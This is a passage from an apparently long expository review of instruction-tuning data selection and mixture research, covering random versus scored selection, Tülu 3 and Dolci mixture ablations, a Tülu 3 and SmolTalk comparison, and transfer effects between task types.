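| Average of five draws | 58.11 | 53.00 | 59.16 | 53.35 |
| Best random draw | 59.26 | 54.01 | 59.55 | 54.35 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 50.79 | 53.81 | 53.52 |
| IFD | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
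| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 53.45 | 59.70 | 52.06 |
| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |
| Whole pool | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |

No method was significantly better than random selection. The lowest of the 24 p-values was 0.30, far above the usual 0.05 cutoff. But the test was weak. As Xia and colleagues describe it, they compared a method's scores across the benchmarks with the random runs' scores on the same benchmarks. Scores ranged from about 30 on IFEval to over 80 on GSM8K, a spread that would hide a gain of one or two points.

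Counting wins leads to much the same conclusion, though. A method no better than random would have a one in six chance of beating all five random draws, so we would expect about four wins across 24 results. There were five. Ten results were worse than all five draws, and eight of those came from LESS, IFD and cross-entropy. The evidence for a real advantage is strongest for ZIP, which had leads of more than a point over the random average on WildChat but fell slightly below it on OpenHermes with Llama3. ZIP also took about a week to select 50,000 examples.

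Some of the failures have simple explanations. The OpenHermes examples selected by IFD had very short prompts, averaging 42 tokens. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the loss calculation, which tends to give short texts extreme values. Cross-entropy selection favored long responses, often to simple prompts. When they applied some of the scores within clusters, to spread the choices across the pool, cross-entropy selection improved by about 5 points on Llama3 and 3 on Qwen2 with OpenHermes, which brought it close to the average for random selection but not above it. IFD selection improved on Llama3 but got slightly worse on Qwen2.

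Xia and colleagues' test was unfair to LESS, which needs examples of a target task. They wanted a general assistant, so they gave it 1,000 random examples from the same pool instead. LESS could then do little more than select examples that resembled the pool itself. They also had to simplify DiverseEvol so that it would fit in memory.

Random selection, which the study's title calls "almost all you need," did not always match training on the full pool. Llama3 scored 57.17 when trained on all of OpenHermes and 54.01 with the best random draw. Most of this gap came from GSM8K, where the scores were 73.2 and 59.6. Increasing the random draws to 50,000 examples raised the average GSM8K score from 57.2 to 64.4, so Llama3 was still gaining from more of OpenHermes's math data. Adding more WildChat data brought no such gain.

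The published tables also contain at least one probable copying error. Llama3 has the same two IFEval scores, 46.40 and 49.72, after training on all of OpenHermes and after training on all of WildChat. Two separate runs are very unlikely to match so exactly, so one of the whole-pool averages for Llama3 may be wrong. The GSM8K gap doesn't depend on these scores. Three WildChat results for Llama3 with 50,000 examples also repeat the 10,000-example results in every column, so they can't be used as evidence about larger selections.

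### Comparing OpenHermes with WildChat

The random draws also allow a comparison of the pools. WildChat scored higher than OpenHermes on both Llama3 (53.35 to 53.00) and Qwen2 (59.16 to 58.11). This surprised Xia and colleagues, who expected OpenHermes to do better because WildChat's conversations are noisier and sometimes change subject.

The Llama3 gap is small enough to be chance, since single draws from the same pool differed by up to 2.4 points. The Qwen2 gap is more likely to be real, at about two and a half times its standard error. The Qwen2 gap comes entirely from IFEval. WildChat's random sets led by 3.7 points on both versions of that test, while OpenHermes was slightly ahead on the average of the other tests. Counting IFEval once instead of twice would have roughly halved WildChat's lead.

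The two sets of 10,000 examples also differed in length. WildChat examples average 1,142 tokens and OpenHermes examples 354, so the WildChat sets held about 11.4 million tokens and the OpenHermes sets about 3.5 million, before the software cut off the longest conversations. For a developer who pays for training by the token, 10,000 WildChat examples cost as much as about 32,000 OpenHermes examples, so a fair comparison at equal cost would use those numbers.

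The larger random draws roughly approximate that test. Qwen2 averaged 58.23 with 50,000 OpenHermes examples (about 17.7 million tokens), still below its 59.16 with 10,000 WildChat examples, so the amount of text probably doesn't explain WildChat's lead on this model. Llama3 gained enough on math from the extra OpenHermes data that a comparison at equal tokens could well favor OpenHermes. Neither result isolates the effect of using human rather than synthetic prompts, because the pools also differ in their teacher models, subjects and number of turns.

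### Selecting by length

The difference in length prompted Xia and colleagues to test selecting examples by their length in tokens. They divided each pool into clusters and used this method to select examples from each cluster in proportion to its size.

| Selection of 10,000 examples | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five random draws | 58.11 | 53.00 | 59.16 | 53.35 |
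| Length within clusters | 58.20 | 56.23 | 58.58 | 55.51 |

Llama3 improved by 3.2 points with OpenHermes and 2.2 with WildChat, and on both pools it scored higher than with any of the six earlier methods. Qwen2 gained almost nothing on one pool and lost a little on the other. Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models benefit most from long texts.

Length takes almost no compute to calculate, so choosing long examples is an attractive rule for a model like Llama3. However, it also means training on more text, because the random sets had the same number of examples but not the same number of tokens. The extra text could account for some or all of the gain. With 50,000 examples from OpenHermes, the length rule gave Llama3 an average of 55.35, below the best random draw's 55.62. Diddee and Ippolito's longest-response rule had also failed to beat random selection consistently.

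### Selecting for known tasks

Selection looks more promising for developers who know what they want a model to do. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a method that beat random selection from pools of 5.8 million and 4.8 million examples. These were the pools behind Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, rebuilt without the developers' limits on how much to take from each source.

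The RDS+ method starts with a small set of query examples that represent the tasks the model should do well. It runs a language model over each query and each pool example, and takes the vector that the last layer produces for each token. It averages these vectors into one, giving later tokens more weight because their vectors reflect more of the text. In a three-token example, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

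Software then compares the vectors by cosine similarity. It cycles through the queries, adding the most similar example left in the pool for each one, until the selection is full. To build one dataset for several tasks, it cycles through the tasks in the same way. Averaging each example's scores across tasks gave results about 3 points worse, because examples similar to GSM8K scored higher overall and would have crowded out those for open-ended chat.

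The next table shows average scores on seven tests for Llama 2 7B. For the first two columns, Ivison and colleagues selected data and trained a separate model for each test. For the last column, they trained one model for all seven tests.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
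| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

With real target examples, LESS beat random selection, which suggests that its earlier failure came from the random targets. Ivison and colleagues didn't have enough compute to run LESS on the full pool. RDS+ improved by 4 points when it had more data to choose from, while IFD and the highest-loss rule got worse. A larger pool contains more of the odd examples that those two methods tend to select.

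IFD had a poor average but did well on one benchmark, AlpacaEval. With 326,000 examples, it scored 57.4 there, compared with 45.6 for RDS+, but only 17.0 on SQuAD, where the model must find a short answer in a passage and random selection scored 87.9. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared selections from smaller datasets and similarly found that IFD did better than Deita on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on BBH.

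Three differences help explain why Ivison and colleagues beat random selection and Xia and colleagues did not. The most important is that RDS+ had examples of the test tasks. Its queries included eight worked problems from GSM8K's standard prompt and 50 AlpacaEval prompts, which the researchers kept out of the final test. More than half of RDS+'s lead over balanced random selection came from GSM8K. Xia and colleagues gave their methods no information about the tests, just as a developer building a general assistant would have none.

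Random selection was also easier to beat in the Tülu 2 pool. About 94% of the pool came from FLAN and OpenOrca, so a random draw contained little else. Just balancing the sources raised the score by 3 points. More than half of OpenHermes came from SlimOrca, but Teknium had already limited how much each source contributed. Finally, the main selection had 326,000 examples rather than 10,000, which left room for many examples of each skill.

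Ivison and colleagues partly tested the first explanation by using queries from outside their benchmarks. With Arena-Hard questions as queries, RDS+ averaged 50.4, almost as high as before. With WildChat prompts it averaged 47.8, barely above balanced random selection. When they used Arena-Hard queries to select 939,000 examples from the Tülu 3 pool for Llama 3.1 8B, the average was only 67.3, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection and 76.1 for RDS+ with queries from the benchmarks. The Arena-Hard selection had the best AlpacaEval score but did very badly at giving short answers from passages. Queries that resemble only one kind of use can therefore produce a dataset that does worse on average than a random one.

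RDS+ also beat mixtures assembled by hand, scoring 50.9 to Tülu 2's 49.5 and 76.1 to Tülu 3's 73.3. The Tülu developers had not chosen their data for exactly these seven tests, so the comparison somewhat favors RDS+. Ivison and colleagues trained on each RDS+ selection only once, while their scores for randomly selected data are averages of three runs.

### When targeted selection is worth the cost

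By Ivison and colleagues' formula, scoring the 5.8 million examples with RDS+ took as much computation as training on about 1.9 million of them. A developer could instead use that computation to train on a much larger random set. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ was the better use of computation only for selections of roughly 326,000 examples or more. At that size, the model trained on the RDS+ selection scored 50.9, about the same as the 50.8 from training on the whole pool.

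Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, found that many powerful selection methods were almost never the best use of a fixed compute budget. They estimated that gradient-based methods make sense only when the model being trained is about ten times the size of the model scoring the data, and loss-based methods when it is about five times the size. An obvious way to save compute is therefore to score data for a large model with a small one, and this worked reasonably well for RDS+. Across eight trained models, the average score was 61.9 with a 1.5-billion-parameter selector and 63.0 with the best selector, Llama 2 7B.

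In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) examined why targeted methods work by separating how a method measures similarity from how it picks examples. For each of five tasks, they ranked a Tülu 2 pool by similarity to the queries, divided it into ten bands and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. When they ranked the pool using LESS's gradients, the loss on the queries rose steadily from the nearest band to the farthest. When they used RDS+ or ordinary embeddings, the loss hardly followed the ranking.

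But a lower loss didn't reliably mean a better model. In the nearest band, ordinary embeddings gave higher test scores than LESS on four of the five tasks, even though their loss was much higher. In selections of up to 10,000 examples, LESS did best on three tasks and RDS+ did best on math. When Nayak and colleagues switched pools, though, RDS+ and the embeddings matched or beat LESS.

The selection rule also mattered. The original LESS method scores each pool example by its highest similarity to any query and takes the top-scoring examples. This did worse than picking the best match for each query in turn, probably because the top-scoring examples matched only some of the queries. Xia and colleagues used the original rule, so their version of LESS had this disadvantage as well as random targets.

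Nayak and colleagues found that targeted selection helped most when the subset was small, and that random selection often caught up as subsets grew toward 10,000 examples. They also derived an upper limit on the advantage of targeted selection, which shrinks as the subset grows. The pool also matters. When a skill is rare in a very large, lopsided pool, even a big random sample may contain too little of it, which may explain why Ivison and colleagues still saw gains from targeted selection at 326,000 examples.

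Newer papers report further gains. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) compressed the vectors that describe each example and selected 70,000 examples from a pool of 2 million. This subset beat RDS+ by 1.4 points and the full pool by 0.7. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) beat the best competing method by a relative 1% to 3% with selections of 10,000 examples. *H-MSAE* (2026) chose 50,000 of Tülu 3's 939,000 examples and beat both a random set and the full mixture, though its advantage over other selection methods was larger on subjective tests than on objective ones. These gains are mostly small, and the methods' own developers designed the experiments. IFD and LESS also looked good in their developers' experiments before others tested them on larger pools or with different targets.

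### What better datasets have in common

Selection studies start with one pool and vary the subset. *OpenDataArena*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, compared whole datasets instead, so it can show which measurable properties go with high scores. It trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B on about 120 datasets and tested the resulting models on 22 benchmarks of general ability, math, code and reasoning. It also measured each dataset with simple counts, LLM judges and trained scoring models, and rated the prompts separately from the full examples.

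A dataset's average response length was the best overall predictor of the trained model's scores, with a rank correlation of 0.40. The correlation was 0.81 in math but −0.29 in code, where datasets with longer responses tended to lead to slightly lower scores. The developers suggest that written-out steps help a model learn to reason, and that good code is concise.

Most measures of the prompt alone predicted results poorly. Prompt complexity had little correlation with results, and prompt clarity correlated negatively with math scores (−0.51). Measures of the complete example, such as whether the response was correct and complete, usually correlated positively with results. A score estimating how likely a prompt is to need step-by-step thinking had a correlation of 0.54 in code but −0.69 in math, so filtering by it could improve a coding dataset and harm a math one.

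The striking math result may partly reflect other improvements that accompany longer responses, so it doesn't show that making responses longer would improve them. The datasets with the longest responses contain reasoning traces, and OpenThoughts3 averages over 14,000 tokens per response. These datasets are usually newer and use stronger teachers. With Qwen2.5 as the base model throughout, average math scores rose from about 35 for datasets released in 2023 to about 56 for those from the third quarter of 2025. The lineage study also found that many of the datasets share sources, so the 120 datasets provide fewer than 120 independent observations.

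Choosing the top-ranked dataset could work for math, where the rankings with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.35 for science and 0.28 for code, and it was −0.32 for general datasets. The ranking's developers think Qwen3 had already learned what most general datasets teach. They also compared only datasets near the top of at least one ranking, which may have lowered the correlations. Leaving out datasets that do badly on both models removes much of the agreement between the rankings. Even so, a general dataset's rank on an older model is a poor reason to choose it for a newer one.

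## Setting the proportions of skills and measuring their effect

After choosing good examples, a developer still has to decide how many should cover math, code, ordinary chat and other skills. No formula gives the right proportions in advance, so most developers pick a mixture, train on it and run ablations to learn what each part contributes.

### How a mixture ablation works

A mixture ablation usually changes one data source. The developer can train one model on the full mixture and another on everything except that source. The developer can also add the source to a small base set, or replace it with an equal number of examples from another source.

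Removing a source measures what it adds to the rest of the mixture. If two sources both teach algebra, removing either one may change little, but removing both would cause the model to lose much of its algebra skill. Adding a source to a small base set can instead overstate its value, because the first math source will look valuable even if the final mixture would have plenty of math without it.

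Removing a tenth of the examples also cuts training by a tenth if the number of passes through the data stays the same. To check whether this caused a drop in performance, the developer can train another model after deleting the same number of examples at random from the whole mixture. If that model does just as badly, having less data explains the drop.

Some differences in scores between training runs are due to chance. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with five random seeds, and its average scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A one-point difference between data mixes would therefore exceed this variation in the smaller model, but could be due to chance in the larger one.

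Scores on single benchmarks are noisier than averages across several. *Olmo 3* (2025) tested 14 finished models three times each. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points on GPQA, 1.2 on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval, but only 0.2 on MMLU. Retraining the models would have added more variation. Testing also took 10% to 20% of the team's computing budget while they developed the recipe.

### Shares by row and by token

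"Half the mixture" can mean half the examples or half the tokens. Suppose a developer combines 10,000 WildChat examples, which average 1,142 tokens, with 10,000 OpenHermes examples, which average 354. Each source supplies 50% of the examples, but WildChat supplies 1,142/(1,142 + 354), or 76%, of the tokens.

The share that matters in training depends on how the software averages the loss. Take one example from each source, with total losses l₁ and l₂ over n₁ and n₂ tokens. For simplicity, suppose that every token belongs to a response. The software can average over tokens or over examples:

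$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{l_1 + l_2}{n_1 + n_2} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{l_1}{n_1} + \frac{l_2}{n_2}\right)$$

The first formula weights every token equally, so the WildChat example supplies 76% of the terms. The second gives each example half the total weight, so a token in the short example counts 3.2 times as much as one in the long example. In real training, the loss leaves out prompt tokens, so each example's share under the first formula depends only on response lengths.

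Lambert and colleagues found that software could switch between these formulas without the developer noticing. Models trained with their own code were doing worse than models trained in other setups, and they traced most of the gap to Hugging Face's Transformers library. When a batch is too big for a GPU's memory, the software processes it in pieces. The library averaged the loss over the tokens in each piece and then averaged the pieces, so two examples in the same piece were weighted by their token counts, while two examples in separate pieces counted equally. Changing a memory setting could therefore change the effective mixture. They switched to summing the loss, which gives every token the same weight and generally worked better on their early mixtures.

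Reasoning traces greatly widen the gap between a dataset's share of rows and its share of tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later model in the Olmo family, lists a reasoning set with 2.9 million rows and 47.6 billion tokens, and an ordinary assistant set with 2.2 million rows and 3.4 billion tokens. Merging the two would make reasoning data 58% of the rows and 93% of the tokens. The developers included three copies of their tool-use data in the reasoning set, which raised that data's share of the set's tokens from about 2.5% to 7%.

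The shares in the rest of this section are by row, because developers usually publish them that way.

### The first broad comparison

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues also trained LLaMA 13B on a mixture of seven of their twelve pools. It combined four human-written sources (FLAN V2, Dolly, OpenAssistant and CoT, a set of academic tasks with written-out reasoning) with GPT4-Alpaca, Code-Alpaca and ShareGPT. They named the models trained on this mixture Tülu. The table compares the mixture with the best single pool on each test. One of the tests, TyDiQA, has questions in 11 languages.

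| Test | Base model | Best single pool | Its score | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.3 | FLAN V2 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
| GSM8K | 14.5 | CoT | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| BBH | 39.3 | CoT | 41.9 | 43.3 |
| TyDiQA | 43.2 | Super-NaturalInstructions | 50.2 | 45.6 |
| HumanEval | 28.6 | GPT4-Alpaca | 36.6 | 35.9 |
| AlpacaEval | not tested | ShareGPT | 70.5 | 56.5 |

No pool was best on every test. The mixture came first on only two tests, but it had the highest average score, 45.2, compared with 42.0 for ShareGPT.

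The mixture did well mainly because it had no severe weakness. Super-NaturalInstructions was best on TyDiQA, but training on it cut the BBH score from 39.3 to 4.5. Training on ShareGPT lowered the TyDiQA score from 43.2 to 30.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that models lose skills that are missing from their new training data, since most of the pools had little text in languages other than English and few worked solutions.

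On AlpacaEval, the mixture scored 14 points lower than ShareGPT alone. The judge is biased toward long answers, so it is worth checking the averages without that test. The mixture then averages 42.9, compared with 39.5 for CoT and 36.3 for ShareGPT, which makes the case for mixing stronger.

The mixture's advantage was less general with the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The mixture averaged 56.7 and ShareGPT alone averaged 56.3. ShareGPT matched or beat the mixture on every test except TyDiQA, where it scored 31.6 to the mixture's 56.6. At this size, the other six sources mostly helped preserve the one skill that TyDiQA measures.

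Wang and colleagues simply joined the datasets, so each one's share depended on its size. Their study is good evidence for using varied sources, but it can't show which proportions are best.

### How Tülu 3 set its proportions

Lambert and colleagues chose the proportions for Tülu 3 more deliberately. They trained Llama 3.1 on the older Tülu 2 mixture and identified the skills on which it trailed the best models. For each skill, they built a specialized mixture to estimate how well the model could do on it, ignoring its other scores. They combined these mixtures, then repeatedly added, removed and shrank datasets to improve the skills that still lagged. The final mixture has 939,344 examples.

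| Skill | Examples | Share | Largest source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 334,252 | 35.6% | Persona-based competition-style problems |
| Code | 142,275 | 15.1% | Evol CodeAlpaca |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% | WildChat (GPT-4 conversations) |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 11.8% | WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, equally |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11.2% | FLAN V2 |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | 10.6% | Aya |
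| Exact instructions | 29,980 | 3.2% | Persona-based prompts |

Tülu 3's mixture would have been very different if the available datasets had been sampled in proportion to their size. It uses only 50,000 of the almost 22 million examples in OpenMathInstruct 2. It also uses WildChat in place of ShareGPT, which Lambert and colleagues excluded because its users had never agreed to training on their conversations.

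About 30% of the mixture is persona data, generated to fill gaps. GPT-4o wrote the math problems, coding tasks and detailed instructions, using personas from a collection of about 250,000. GPT-4o also solved the math problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python programs to solve the coding tasks.

### What changed when Tülu 3 lost a part

After settling on the mixture, Lambert and colleagues removed four parts of it in turn and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model each time. The averages cover twelve tests, including four not shown here.

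| Data removed | Average | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 62.1 | 67.9 | 86.2 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 58.9 | 61.0 | 65.6 | 85.3 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Safety | 58.0 | 62.0 | 68.3 | 84.5 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Persona | 58.6 | 62.4 | 68.3 | 84.5 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
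| Math | 58.2 | 62.2 | 68.9 | 86.0 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

All four averages fell by more than the variation between seeds. Removing WildChat had the broadest effect. The AlpacaEval 2 score dropped by two fifths, and most other scores fell by a point or two. The safety score rose by 2 points, so the chat data may have slightly weakened the model's refusals.

Removing the safety data lowered scores on the safety tests by 18 points. The other eleven scores fell by only 0.6 points on average, which supports Lambert and colleagues' view that safety data is largely independent of the rest. A developer can probably add it without losing much performance on other tasks.

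Without the persona data, IFEval fell by 19 points, which accounts for the entire drop in the average. The other eleven tests averaged 58.9 with the persona data and 59.0 without it. Lambert and colleagues say that the GSM8K score dropped too, but in their table it rose from 76.2 to 76.8. MATH and HumanEval did fall, by less than 2 points each.

One explanation is that other sources already covered math and coding. Without the persona data, the mixture still had more than 114,000 math examples from OpenMathInstruct 2 and NuminaMath, and 107,000 coding examples. Nothing else in the mixture concentrated on exact instructions. The persona prompts also use the 25 kinds of constraint that IFEval tests, such as a set number of paragraphs, so the model had practiced the test's format even if it had never seen the questions. The IFEval gain may therefore overstate the general benefit.

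Removing the math data lowered the GSM8K score by 12 points and the MATH score by 8. No other score improved by more than about a point, so devoting over a third of the mixture to math did little harm to other skills. But the total number of examples was not fixed in these runs, and a developer limited to 100,000 would have to drop another example for every math problem added.

Removing each part of the mixture also left less training data, over a third less in the math run. Lambert and colleagues found that training on proportional samples of the mixture gave worse average results than training on all of it, so part of each loss may come from having less data. But less data alone wouldn't explain why the largest losses were in the skills the removed data was meant to teach.

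### Dolci, the data behind Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI published Dolci, its successor to the Tülu 3 data, with the Olmo 3 models in late 2025. The institute used Dolci Think to train the reasoning model and Dolci Instruct to train an ordinary assistant.

The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used 2,268,468 examples. Math and science made up 42% of them, code 30%, chat and exact instructions 20%, and multilingual and safety data about 4% each. In Tülu 3, safety data made up almost 12%. The number of safety examples fell only from about 111,000 to 90,000, so the safety share shrank mostly because the reasoning data grew.

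This mixture is less varied than its row counts suggest. OpenThoughts3 supplied 752,997 of the math rows, but these cover only about 50,000 different questions because each question has up to 16 responses.

Real users' prompts from WildChat account for 302,406 of the about 2.1 million examples in Dolci Instruct, or 14%, compared with less than 4% in Dolci Think. Another 11% teach the model to use tools, a skill that has no separate category in Tülu 3. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reused the recipe, reprints the Dolci Instruct counts.

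To choose what went into Dolci Think, the developers started with 100,000 examples from an extended version of OpenThoughts3. For each variant, they either added as many as 100,000 examples from one category or replaced the code examples with others, then trained a model from the previous Olmo generation on the resulting dataset. The table shows five of the nine tests.

| Training data | Average of nine | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
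|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base set | 39.2 | 52.4 | 74.6 | 35.4 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| + WildChat and OpenAssistant | 44.2 | 58.3 | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| + persona-based exact instructions | 45.9 | 64.1 | 74.5 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| + safety | 40.9 | 53.8 | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| + SYNTHETIC-2 (verified reasoning) | 47.3 | 66.5 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 26.9 | 53.4 |
| Code replaced with Nemotron code | 34.5 | 48.6 | 74.4 | 22.6 | 16.6 | 26.6 |
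| Code replaced with Dolci Python | 36.9 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 30.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

Some sources affected skills well beyond the one they were meant to teach. Exact-instruction data raised the MMLU score by almost 12 points, although it contains few facts. A model trained only on long reasoning may have known many of the answers but failed to give them in the required form. The exact-instruction data also lowered HumanEval by 10 points. Most of the additions lowered HumanEval, which extra training can't explain. Extra training could explain some of the gains, since a full addition doubled the size of the training set.

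The developers say each dataset generally helped on at least one test, and they kept a portion of everything they tried. With nine tests, that is a lenient rule. Replacing the base set's code with Nemotron's lowered eight of the nine scores. Only GPQA rose, by 2 points, and repeated GPQA scores for the same model typically vary by 1.5 points. The final mixture still has 113,777 Nemotron examples, but the experiment doesn't show that they did harm, because they were added to the other code instead of replacing it.

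They also looked at WildChat's topics and found that the model behaved better after they removed or cut back unsuitable requests, such as requests for images and large numbers of simple greetings. They judged this by trying out the model, not with a benchmark.

### Tülu 3 against SmolTalk

*Fixing It in Post* compares Tülu 3 with SmolTalk, Hugging Face's mixture for small models. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label each example's task and grade its prompt from very poor to excellent. They scored most responses either with Llama, on a scale from 0 to 5, or with a reward model. They also recorded whether each example had one turn or several.

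| | Tülu 3 | SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn examples | 95% | 30% |
| Multi-turn examples | 5% | 70% |
| Math | 36% | 23% |
| Information seeking | 25% | 20% |
| Coding | 15% | 13% |
| Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice | about 10% | about 30% |

SmolTalk's multi-turn math and code come mostly from Magpie-Ultra, a set of three-turn conversations made with an extended version of the Magpie method. The rest of the mixture includes tasks created for rewriting, summarizing and meeting constraints. Both datasets had well-written prompts, with over 80% rated good or excellent.

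The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and the much smaller SmolLM2-1.7B on each dataset with the same settings. The averages cover 14 tests.

| Test | Llama, Tülu 3 | Llama, SmolTalk | SmolLM2, Tülu 3 | SmolLM2, SmolTalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50.32 | 51.38 | 35.16 | 35.49 |
| MMLU | 62.90 | 62.88 | 49.71 | 47.88 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.41 | 55.74 | 44.04 | 44.74 |
| BBH | 39.06 | 45.50 | 36.66 | 37.81 |
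| IFEval | 74.09 | 74.51 | 60.25 | 56.83 |
| GSM8K | 74.37 | 74.75 | 49.43 | 52.46 |
| HumanEval | 58.54 | 54.51 | 1.83 | 1.83 |

SmolTalk had the higher average on both models, but nearly two thirds of its lead on Llama came from one test, TruthfulQA. Tülu 3's larger share of math brought no advantage on GSM8K. Llama did solve about seven more of HumanEval's 164 problems with Tülu 3 than with SmolTalk. SmolLM2, the smaller model, solved only three with either dataset, so its HumanEval results don't show which dataset is better for coding.

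None of the 14 tests involves a multi-turn conversation, so they did not measure the biggest difference between the datasets. In the LIMA experiments, just 30 multi-turn examples clearly improved a model's conversations, and a fair test of SmolTalk would have to measure whether it brings a similar improvement.

### What quality filtering removed

The same researchers then tried to build a better mixture from the two datasets. They drew about 100,000 representative examples from each and kept only those with excellent prompts. Multi-turn examples also needed the top response grade, and single-turn examples needed a grade above the median. About 80,000 examples passed.

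The filter unintentionally changed the balance of tasks. Information seeking fell to 12%, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. The researchers thought that this and similar categories contained much of the data that teaches instruction following, so they restored about 3,000 examples from underrepresented tasks by slightly loosening the grade requirements.

| Trial data | Llama average | Llama IFEval | Llama GSM8K | Llama HumanEval | SmolLM2 average | SmolLM2 IFEval |
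|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 100,000 | 48.07 | 66.03 | 65.88 | 50.61 | 33.73 | 49.13 |
| SmolTalk, 100,000 | 48.88 | 65.66 | 67.70 | 52.44 | 34.32 | 47.90 |
| Quality filter only, 80,000 | 48.33 | 64.38 | 66.64 | 48.76 | 33.93 | 49.19 |
| With 3,000 restored, 83,000 | 48.55 | 63.94 | 69.45 | 51.22 | 34.19 | 52.50 |

Restoring the examples raised the averages by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. Llama gained 2.8 points on GSM8K and solved four more HumanEval problems, but its IFEval score fell slightly, even though the researchers had chosen the examples partly to improve instruction following. SmolLM2's IFEval score rose by 3.3 points. These mixed results only modestly support the researchers' explanation. The change in task shares is clearer evidence that a quality score can alter a mixture unnoticed.

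Applying the full recipe to Tülu 3 and SmolTalk produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3 and 27% fewer than SmolTalk. With TuluTalk, Llama averaged 51.62 and SmolLM2 averaged 35.89, the highest score for each model in the comparison.

These results suggest that TuluTalk matched SmolTalk with less data. Its leads of 0.24 points on Llama and 0.40 on SmolLM2 are too small to show that it is better. For comparison, changing only the seed moved Tülu 3's 8B average by up to 0.3 points. Both trial versions had also trailed the SmolTalk sample on both models, though with up to a fifth fewer examples.

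Filtering may not explain that either. TuluTalk combines two datasets with different strengths, and a random sample of 808,000 examples from both might have done as well, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

The published tables also contain errors. In the final results, the GPQA and MuSR rows are identical for every model and dataset. The reported averages imply GPQA scores of about 28 to 29 for Llama with Tülu 3, SmolTalk and TuluTalk, not the printed 38 to 43, so someone probably copied the MuSR scores into the GPQA row. In the trial results for SmolLM2, the HellaSwag row repeats the GSM8K row, and the averages imply HellaSwag scores of about 53. The averages seem sound, so the overall comparison still holds.

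### When one task helps another but not the reverse

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, used 751 training runs to test whether adding more kinds of task is safe and whether the sources most similar to the target are the most useful, as developers often assume.

One study used GPT-5-mini to turn passages from 110 papers on how the brain controls movement into eight types of task, including definitions, multiple-choice questions, multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and critiques of a study's methods. Every training run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the types chosen for that run. The training data never included the type being tested, so the score measured only what the model had learned from the other types.

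They then estimated the effect of each source S on each target T with a linear model:

$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_{S} \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S$$

Here y is the predicted accuracy on T after training on mixture M, μ is a constant, and z is 1 if the mixture includes source S and 0 if it doesn't. Each β is the estimated effect of one source on one target, so the effect of definitions on multi-hop questions can differ from the effect of multi-hop questions on definitions.

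On Qwen3-32B, replacing an average source with definitions raised multi-hop accuracy by 5.3 points, but replacing it with multi-hop questions lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points. Clear reversals like this occurred in 3 of the 28 pairs on Qwen and 4 on Mistral-24B. The effects in the two directions differed in size in about half the pairs. A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't represent these differences.

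Critiques had the largest effect, lowering multi-hop accuracy by almost 10 points on both models compared with an average source. Before training, Qwen got 20% of the multi-hop questions right. Training on equal parts of all seven other types, including critiques, raised this only to 22%. When the researchers left out critiques and two other types that had harmful effects in the linear model, training raised accuracy to 34%.

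These results also weaken the common argument for adding tasks because accuracy rises with the number of sources. That number is the sum of the z values, so the rise shows only that the average source helps, and an individual source could still do harm. In the Qwen runs, knowing which sources were present explained 77% of the variation in a target's accuracy, while the number of sources explained 11%.

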